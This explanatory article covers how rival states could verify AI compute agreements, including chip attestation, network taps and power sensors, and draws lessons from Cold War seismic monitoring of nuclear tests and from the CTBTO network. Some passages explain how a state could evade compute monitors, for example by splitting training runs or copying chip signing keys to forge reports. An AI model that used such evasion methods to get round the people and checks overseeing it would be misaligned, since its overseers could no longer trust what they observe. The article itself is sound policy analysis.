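# Verifying AI agreements between hostile states

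## What AI verification checks, and what it loses when states turn hostile

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear weapons by exchanging data, admitting each other's inspectors and monitoring each other from a distance. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has studied how governments could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), so that one state could confirm that another trains and uses powerful AI systems only as it has promised. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use two terms from computer security, "prover" for the state whose compliance is in question and "verifier" for the state or body that checks it.

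Most of the proposed methods assume that the prover keeps cooperating by admitting inspectors, sending data and leaving the monitoring equipment alone. But relations between rivals do break down. The rupture is the moment when the prover expels the inspectors and stops the agreed exchanges. Some methods would still give a verifier useful assurance the day after the rupture, while others would give it none.

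States want verification because one-sided restraint is a bad bargain. Baker and colleagues describe an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction unless its developer secured it. A state that secures its own system is still in danger if a rival doesn't, and it has also weakened its own AI industry. Mutual restraint is better, but only if each side can tell that the other is holding back. The distrust is mutual. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong complains that when the US company Anthropic released its Mythos model, outsiders learned little about who had assessed it, and that the standards came mostly from US institutions.

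Verification also carries a risk of espionage, since whatever an inspector can see in a data centre, a spy can see too. States have accepted this kind of risk before, in nuclear inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes their acceptance to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable, and assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would hold a similar belief.

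The talks of 2026 have so far given that assumption little support. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account of the agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI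 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), included no way of checking that promise. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A rule to check

To compare the methods, suppose that two rival states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Each state can still train models of any size but must report its largest runs, so it would violate the agreement by leaving out a run or misdescribing one.

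Consider a site with 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the site achieves 40% of its theoretical speed. It then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second,

and reaches 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The time grows in proportion as the number of chips falls. With 10,000 chips the run takes about 290 days, and with 1,000 nearly eight years. A state that secretly diverted a tenth of the large site's work would therefore also cross the line in about 290 days. A monitor that can measure the site's activity only to within ten per cent might never notice. The smallest violation that a mechanism can be expected to notice is its detection threshold, and for this rule the threshold matters as much as whether the mechanism works at all.

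Proposals in this literature often count computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a far stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training itself. Baker and colleagues explain that computation is easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up so little space that a state could hide them almost anywhere. Their methods cover work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The example is well within that range, since 5,000 of its chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26.

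### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, two for computing that the prover has reported (declared use) and two for computing that it has not (undeclared use).

The verifier has to establish that the prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims. A state might report that its site spent March training a weather model when the chips were training a system for cyberattacks. The verifier also has to establish that the declared work meets the rules, because an accurate declaration can still describe something forbidden. If an agreement only requires states to declare their work, this second check involves little. It involves more if the agreement adds conditions, such as a ban on training with certain biological data or a safety test before release.

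On the undeclared side, the verifier needs assurance that known data centres do no work beyond what the prover has reported. The work done on the diverted tenth of the site is an example of such unreported work. The verifier also needs assurance that the prover has no hidden data centres and no large collection of chips scattered over many small sites. These last two subgoals make up completeness, the assurance that the prover left nothing relevant out of its declarations, which a state can fail to provide even if its declarations pass every check for truth.

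All four subgoals have to be met at once, because a prover that wants to cheat will pick whichever one gives it the lowest chance of being caught. A scheme that would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres would therefore catch that prover 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that a prover could split a violation, placing half of a large run in the spare hours of a known site and half in a hidden one, so that each half stays under the limit that applies there. They suggest setting the limit for each subgoal at about half of the limit in the agreement. In the example, that means looking for anything above 5 × 10^25 operations, which the large site performs in about two weeks.

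### Six layers

A layer, in the vocabulary of Baker and colleagues, is a family of similar methods that together could serve all four subgoals. They describe six:

1. security features inside the AI chips, which can restrict what software a chip runs and make it log traces of its activity;
2. network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work;
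3. analog sensors, such as power meters, which show roughly how much computing took place, combined with reruns of samples of the declared work on separate, secured chips;
4. whistleblower programmes for staff;
5. interviews of staff;
6. national intelligence activities, including human sources, hacking and intercepted communications.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements because they consider these sources less robust. They point out that locating a data centre falls far short of determining what it is used for.

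Features inside the chips could give the most detailed view, but the verifier would have to trust the company that made the chips. Taps and sensors can be added to some existing hardware. The methods that rely on people need little new technology and could start first, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but that a state could probably still circumvent the chip, tap and sensor layers until research has advanced a good deal.

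Baker and colleagues also call the six layers largely independent, so that a prover who defeats one still faces the others. That holds for technical failures. If a flaw in a chip's security lets the prover falsify its logs, the power meter outside the chip still works. But in a rupture, the prover can close off the logs, taps, meters and interviews at once with a single decision. Of the six layers, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as something a state might manage unilaterally.

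### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Many of the technical methods rest on three ideas from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it from the file, nobody can recover the file from it, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. A state can hand over the hash of a training record today and keep the record secret. If it reveals the record years later, the verifier can compute the hash again and see whether the file has been altered. A hash used this way is called a commitment. It cannot show that the record was true when the prover wrote it. A digital signature ties a message to a key, a secret number known only to its holder. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature but cannot produce one. Attestation puts such a key inside a chip, which then signs statements about its own identity, software or activity.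 Baker and colleagues would combine attestation with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, so that the statements come from software the verifier has examined. The scheme works only if the prover cannot read or replace the key without leaving traces.

Some of the technology for verification already exists. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined secret data without showing the data to one another. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on a model. But Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable.

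Other work is at about the same stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, in which the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its own work, reports a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds a few dozen chips, compared with 100,000 in the example. The startup Lucid Computing runs a second test site on racks of older H100 chips, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring methods and publishes its results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, in some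 cases with existing hardware and in others after major investment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious and calls for further testing and for work with the authorities on both sides. The pilots all run on hardware whose operator has let the monitors in, so they can show whether a method resists cheating but much less about how well it would work if the monitors were expelled.

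### What a rupture removes

When states turn hostile, the verifier loses its inspectors and can no longer count the chips, compare serial numbers or open a server to see whether someone has modified it. It also loses the data feeds. A power meter may keep running inside the building, but its readings no longer reach the verifier.

The need to maintain equipment is easier to overlook. Sensors drift and batteries run down, and a verifier that cannot visit cannot tell a broken device from a sabotaged one. Much of the equipment is also only tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces, which are useful only if someone inspects the device. Baker and colleagues accept tamper-evident chips provided that inspectors check them at random. Tamper-proof equipment would avoid this problem, but it is harder to build.

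The verifier also loses private contact with staff. Interviews stop, and an engineer who might have reported a violation through an agreed programme now has to approach a hostile foreign power. The verifier may also lose help from the company that made the chips, which normally approves their system software and may hold records of who bought them. If that company is in the prover's country, its help ends when relations break down. A company in the verifier's country can still share its sales records, but it cannot make the prover install an update.

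The verifier keeps the information it already holds, such as old declarations, chip counts, measurements and hashes. It also keeps its national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems it operates without the other side's help. How much any one mechanism adds to these depends on the answers to four questions.

Verification methods differ in whether each reading needs the prover's consent. A meter inside a data centre provides readings only for as long as the prover allows it, whereas a seismometer in another country could record a Soviet nuclear test without Soviet consent. Consent given once can be enough, for instance when the prover has already handed over a hash, but in other cases the verifier needs it again every day.

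Once the inspectors have left, a prover can unplug, open and study any verification device on its territory. A trusted cluster is a small computing facility that both sides secure jointly in order to check secret records without disclosing them. If it is on the prover's territory, the verifier loses it too.

A hash of last year's training record is still good evidence about last year, but not about a run that begins tomorrow. If the inspectors leave on 1 March, the site in the example can finish an undeclared run by 30 March. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a verifier can safely go without new information. In the model, a leading state pauses its AI development while a rival six months behind secretly continues. At the start of the pause the rival needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it has been learning from the leader's advances and gains less from them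 as the gap closes. Gan assumes that each side's stock of computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so by month 24 the same gap takes only 5.74 months to close. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that a three-month-old inspection report is worth less late in an agreement than early on.

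If the chips' signing keys are secure, the prover can stop the chips' reports but cannot forge them, and the verifier at least knows which day the reports stopped. If the prover has copied the keys, it can keep sending correctly signed reports that the chips are idle while they train a model, and the verifier sees no gap in the record.

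## How seismologists detected nuclear tests during the Cold War

Western seismologists monitored Soviet nuclear tests with instruments in Norway, the United States and many other countries, where Soviet officials could not tamper with them. A verifier who relies on a signing key inside a chip lacks that protection, because the prover holds the chip. The Soviet Union began testing underground in 1961, and the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site was set up only in July 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In the 25 years between, seismologists recorded most of the tests from abroad. They had far more trouble working out how large the tests were, and settled that question only with Soviet help.

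### From an explosion to a finding

An underground nuclear explosion compresses the rock around it and sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, pulses of compression that pass through the Earth's deep interior. Surface waves arrive later and spread along the ground. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), seismic waves lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, so stations outside even a very large country can monitor it. Stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away do worse because a layer in the upper mantle weakens the waves that reach them.

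A station detects a test if the P wave stands out from the noise of wind, ocean waves and traffic. Analysts can pick out weaker waves by combining the recordings of an array, a group of seismometers a short distance apart. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reproduces a recording that an array in Norway made of a Soviet explosion 3,800 kilometres away. The explosion's yield, the energy it released, was a quarter of a kiloton, equal to 250 tons of TNT, compared with about 13 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. The signal was still about 30 times as strong as the noise.

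Analysts must then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The United States had this problem with RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957 and the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive material below ground. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the US Atomic Energy Commission first said the test had been detected no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But that recording contained numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours, and nothing in it identified any of them as RAINIER.

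Once analysts have matched the signals, they can locate the source from the differences in arrival time if they know how fast waves travel through the rock in between. In December 1961 they did not know this well enough for GNOME, a three-kiloton US test 350 metres deep in a New Mexico salt formation. They estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake.

Seismologists still distinguish most earthquakes from explosions by their depth and location. The Office of Technology Assessment found that more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep to be nuclear tests or happened where a test was implausible. To classify the rest, analysts rely on the fact that an explosion pushes rock outwards about equally in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other along a fault.

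In 1958 experts accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes in a recording. The first P wave from an explosion should push the ground up at every station, while the first from an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. But P waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. In the early 1960s several seismologists found a much better test, which compares surface waves with P waves. An earthquake typically produces surface waves six to eight times as large as those from an explosion with equally strong P waves. In a later study of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, cited by Richards and Zavales, depth and location identified 90% as earthquakes, and the surface-wave comparison classified all the others. Much below magnitude 4, surface waves are usually too weak to measure at long range.

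### How a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield

The last step is to estimate the yield. Seismologists measure the height of the P wave at many stations, correct for distance and take the logarithm to obtain a magnitude, so that a wave ten times as high has a magnitude one unit greater. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Richards and Zavales give a formula published in 1992:

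m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y,

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10.

Suppose that the stations report an average magnitude of 6.08. Then log Y = (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.17, and the yield is about 150 kilotons. If measurement error raises the average by 0.1, to 6.18, the same formula gives about 203 kilotons. An error of less than 2% in the magnitude therefore raises the yield estimate by more than a third. An error of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 275 kilotons.

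Errors of this kind partly cancel out when analysts average many stations. But if they use a formula from the wrong place, every estimate is off in the same direction. For the US test site in Nevada, Richards and Zavales give m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. Applying that formula to the Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.08 gives about 460 kilotons, three times the true figure, because hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. US scientists had seen the effect by 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. Seismologists correct for the difference by subtracting a term called the bias, and its size became central to a diplomatic dispute.

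### Three inspections or seven

On 1 July 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out how states could police a ban on nuclear tests. They had only one contained underground explosion to study, RAINIER. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two US physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

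The Western delegations refused to rely on stations that the Soviet Union would run itself. According to Richards and Zavales, the delegations reasoned that at most stations someone could swap a few wires and make the upward first movement of an explosion register as the downward one of an earthquake. A station inside the country being monitored was therefore useful only if outsiders could supervise it.

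The agreement did not last. In January 1959 US negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada had raised the threshold for reliable identification from five kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, then calculated that a tester could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Soviet delegates asked why the United States, if it wanted a treaty, was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

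Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, the number of such earthquakes was approximately zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the sensitivity of the proposed network and the signal from a given yield. All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was. In 1960 both sides were also ready to accept a limit at magnitude 4.75, which US experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. At the test site near Semipalatinsk, it would have meant about 2.5 kilotons, so this mistake would have worked against the Soviet Union.

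When seismologists could not identify an event, the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States proposed 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union countered with three, an offer it withdrew in November 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his outright opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In a reply published by the American Presidency Project, President John F. Kennedy wrote that his ambassador had already lowered the US request from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped Moscow would make a similar move. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven, while the Soviet Union stayed at two or three.

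Khrushchev regarded more than three on-site inspections as tantamount to spying, while US officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A good estimate of the number of unidentified seismic events would have given the two sides a firmer basis for negotiation. The estimates fell as the data improved, and by 1962 the US government expected only 10 to 15 such events of magnitude 4.75 or above in the Soviet Union each year. But Richards and Zavales doubt that agreeing on a number of inspections would have been enough, because a complete ban probably lacked the votes to pass the US Senate.

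In July 1963, negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this narrower ban removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The treaty contains no verification provisions, and each side was to rely on its national technical means. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

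### Monitoring without Soviet help

Because seismology appeared to have failed in Geneva, the US government greatly increased its funding. Before 1960 it spent about $0.7 million a year on seismology. In 1959 a panel of scientific advisers recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided roughly that much. Much of the money went to Project Vela, a military research programme whose seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. The programme paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations all used the same type of instrument, so analysts could compare their recordings directly. The United States needed the host countries' consent for the stations, but not the Soviet Union's.

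The new stations kept recording Soviet tests as diplomacy broke down. At the end of August 1961, during the confrontation between East and West over Berlin, the Soviet Union ended a testing moratorium that had lasted almost three years. On 11 October it carried out its first underground nuclear test, with a magnitude of about 4.8. Six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded it. The Geneva talks collapsed on 29 January 1962. Four days later the Soviet Union carried out another underground test, and the US Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day. Interpreting the recordings took longer, and few public lists included the October test until the 1980s.

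Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva posts. They also estimate that if countries had cooperated to build it, the Geneva network could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, a tenfold gain in sensitivity.

### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

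On 3 July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists now had to measure the size of each test as well as detect it. The treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two explosions from every geologically distinct testing area, which analysts could have used to work out the bias. But this exchange was to begin only after ratification, and the two governments did not swap the data until June 1988, two years before the US Senate approved the treaty.

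US analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from P waves recorded abroad. They described their accuracy as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. From 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific advisers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction for bias, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment used a correction of 0.35 magnitude units in some of its calculations. If that is right, applying half the correction would leave an error of about 0.175 units, enough to make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of roughly 250 kilotons. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

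Skeptics of the seismic method had serious arguments. No US scientist had ever calibrated the Soviet site with an explosion of known yield. The largest explosions there had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which some analysts took as a sign that cheating had begun. The United States had no independent way under the treaty to check any yields the Soviet Union might report. Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, and that violations of 300 to 450 kilotons would matter militarily.

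The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yields of nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The government estimated that this method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials misused the uncertainty in yield estimates to keep nuclear testing going. They point out that the administrations of the 1970s had found a factor of two good enough, because an undetected violation would bring little military advantage. They say Barker then presented the range of possible error as though it were a range in which the Soviet Union could safely cheat. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 kilotons or below, and the same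 chance of registering above 600. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of three such tests all going undetected was about one in 64,000.

That calculation covers only errors that vary at random from test to test. Soviet planners could have used a constant error to hide every test equally well, but only if they knew about it and it made their explosions look too small. The known bias made Soviet explosions look too large.

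Van der Vink and Paine also blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a test ban could be verified were opposed to one. In 1987 the White House rejected a plan for 12 US seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which Moscow seemed willing to accept, while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet soil. CORRTEX works only when the tester announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it could not be used to verify a complete ban. They quote a Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving office in 1988, that some colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue because it would slow progress towards a ban.

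The official's account is good evidence about some people in the administration, but it doesn't show that everyone who doubted the seismic estimates acted in bad faith. Van der Vink and Paine were also close to the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group that had put its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The yield estimates support them on the charge of cheating. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but when analysts applied the same methods to US tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Some of the statistical work that found the Soviet record consistent with the treaty came from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed US nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to defend Soviet conduct.

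### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The NRDC signed its agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986, during a Soviet moratorium on testing. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, describes what followed. American scientists set up three stations in a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, 200 to 300 kilometres away, and later placed sensors in boreholes about 100 metres deep. When Soviet scientists came that November to choose matching positions around the Nevada test site, the US State Department barred them from Nevada, so they had to choose from a distance. Their three stations began operating in early 1988.

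The two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to calibrate the equipment. They found that three stations at this range could record explosions as small as about 10 tons, and that explosions at Semipalatinsk produced waves more than twice as large as equal explosions in Nevada. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had already known most of this, and that the project mattered because it showed politicians and the public what seismology could do.

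In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at each test site. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX, an instrument placed beside the bomb, measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from long range. The higher figures were within the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX and did not prove a violation, but they showed that on-site measurements could raise false alarms, just as seismometers thousands of kilometres away could.

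The US government refused to release the Soviet yields it received, so outside researchers had less data. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, researchers also had measurements from Norway of another type of seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within about 30%, although four tests are a small sample and the yields came from the Soviet side. Amramina and Pilipenko report that specialists from both countries concluded from the joint experiment that no test at Semipalatinsk had exceeded 150 kilotons. One of Amramina and Pilipenko's institutions, the Institute of Physics of the Earth, had supplied the Soviet team, but the conclusion agrees with the American statistical studies. In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations. That June the two sides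 signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurements, inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the country carrying out the test. The Senate approved the treaty in September.

### What seismologists could not do from abroad

How much cooperation a verifier needed depended on the size of the test it wanted to detect and on whether the tester tried to hide it. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment judged the level of cooperation needed as follows.

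| Size of explosion | What monitoring required |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Stations abroad and other national technical means were enough. No method of hiding a test was credible. |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Stations throughout the Soviet Union, especially near salt deposits, and treaty rules on large chemical explosions and underground cavities. |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Even a dense network inside the country might detect a muffled test without being able to identify it. |

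These limits assume that the tester tries to conceal the explosion. Without concealment, stations abroad could identify explosions down to about one kiloton. So the sceptics had a much better case against a complete ban than against the 150-kiloton limit, because detection of explosions that large was never in doubt and the only dispute was about their size.

Stations inside the monitored country depended on politics in a way that stations abroad did not. In 1979 the United States offered to set up a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then, Soviet troops had intervened in Afghanistan, and new US controls on technology exports prevented delivery of the equipment. The three NRDC stations also depended on their hosts. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and a new agreement that June moved all of them.

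Calibrating seismic estimates of a test's size also required Soviet consent, but only once. After scientists had measured one explosion of known size at Semipalatinsk, they could re-estimate the size of earlier tests there and interpret later ones from abroad, even if relations broke down again. The calibration would have been much less useful if the Soviet Union had moved its tests to different rock.

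### Why the method lasted

Seismology's greatest advantage was that the banned explosion itself produced the signal. A state could not set off a large bomb underground without shaking the Earth, and it could not hide the shaking by switching off a sensor on its territory. Its best hope was to weaken the waves by exploding the bomb in a cavity, but experiments showed that this weakened them less than Latter's theory had predicted. In a US experiment in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966, a cavity reduced the signal about 60-fold, rather than the predicted 200-fold. A Soviet experiment in 1976 with about eight kilotons, in a cavity created by an earlier nuclear explosion, reduced it about 30-fold. Digging a cavity in secret would have been harder still. In 1962 US planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to make one for a test of a tenth of a kiloton. By 1965 they had spent more than that and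 had not begun construction.

If a government closed the seismic stations on its own soil, the network could still detect its tests from stations in other countries, because the waves travelled so far. The same is true of the present international network, which includes many stations outside the nuclear powers.

A seismologist in Norway could also tell from the shape of the waves whether an earthquake or an explosion had caused them. Earthquakes gave analysts daily practice in telling the two apart, without any help from the country testing the weapons. They did little to hide a test, because an explosion's waves contain higher frequencies than those of a large, distant earthquake. In one recording from Norway, a Soviet test of about half a kiloton is hidden by the waves of an earthquake that struck just over a minute earlier. When analysts filter out the low frequencies, the explosion is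 clearly visible.

Different types of seismic wave gave partly independent estimates of yield. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. It does not reduce an error that all three methods share, so calibration still mattered.

Seismic recordings could still reveal tests years later. The National Academy of Sciences counts 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from long-range signals but missed 26, most of which were smaller than a kiloton. Seismologists later found those 26 in the archives of stations in Central Asia, which became available only after the Soviet Union broke up.

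## How the nuclear test monitoring network has fared in recent crises

Recordings from Central Asia are now much easier to obtain. A station in Kazakhstan sends them to Vienna almost at once, and any state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can access them. The station is part of the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Since 2019 the network has faced missing data from Russian stations, Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the treaty, and an American accusation that China carried out a secret test.

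### Four kinds of sensor

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 will be seismic, 11 will record sound in the oceans, and 60 will record infrasound, which is sound in the air too low for people to hear. The other 80 will be radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles, and in some cases radioactive gases, from the air. A chemical explosion can shake the ground as a small nuclear test does, but it does not release fresh fission products.

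Each host country operates the stations on its own soil. A communications system carries the raw data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software and analysts search it for events. The centre then distributes the raw data and its own analyses to the states that have signed the treaty, so Russia receives recordings from American stations and the United States from Russian ones. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty leaves it to the states, rather than the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

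The network is mostly built but lacks a firm legal basis. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Until the treaty takes effect, the organisation runs the network provisionally. Only 42 of the 89 host states have an agreement in force governing work at their stations.

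The delay also rules out on-site inspections, which the treaty allows only after it enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO can only rehearse them. In November 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising in Namibia. Some played the inspectors and others played the state under inspection.

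### Russian stations go silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Radiation levels rose in a nearby city, and US experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the two closest radionuclide stations stopped sending data. At least four of the seven in Russia stopped in the days after the blast, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation in which airborne particles from the blast would have reached the two closest stations just after they stopped sending data.

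Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia sent radionuclide data voluntarily and that the accident was not the organisation's concern. Later that month the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino came back online and began sending the missing data. Zerbo praised the Russian operators for their cooperation.

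The timing was suspicious, but it did not prove that anyone had switched the stations off. Bilibino is in the Russian Far East, far from the accident, and a fault in a shared communications link could have cut off several stations at once. Ryabkov also had a point, since the treaty was not in force and a missile accident is not a nuclear test. Still, the Russian government had the most reason to hide the accident, and it controlled the nearest sensors.

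Russia hosts about a tenth of the network's stations and does not control the others, including the radionuclide stations in Norway and Sweden. After a large explosion, foreign seismic stations can easily make up for one that stops sending data, but radioactive particles drift with the wind and thin out as they travel. A host that cuts off data from the first station downwind may therefore remove the best evidence of a small release, even if every foreign station keeps running.

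### Russia revokes its ratification and keeps sending data

On 2 November 2023, with relations between Russia and the West at their worst in decades because of the war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the treaty. He argued that Russia should have the same options as the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia still completed its part of the monitoring network, though it could have stopped sharing data. *Russia Completes Last IMS Station* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that builders finished the last Russian station, at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk on the Pacific coast, in August 2023. The station was certified in December, a month after the revocation, which brought the Russian total to 32, second only to that of the United States.

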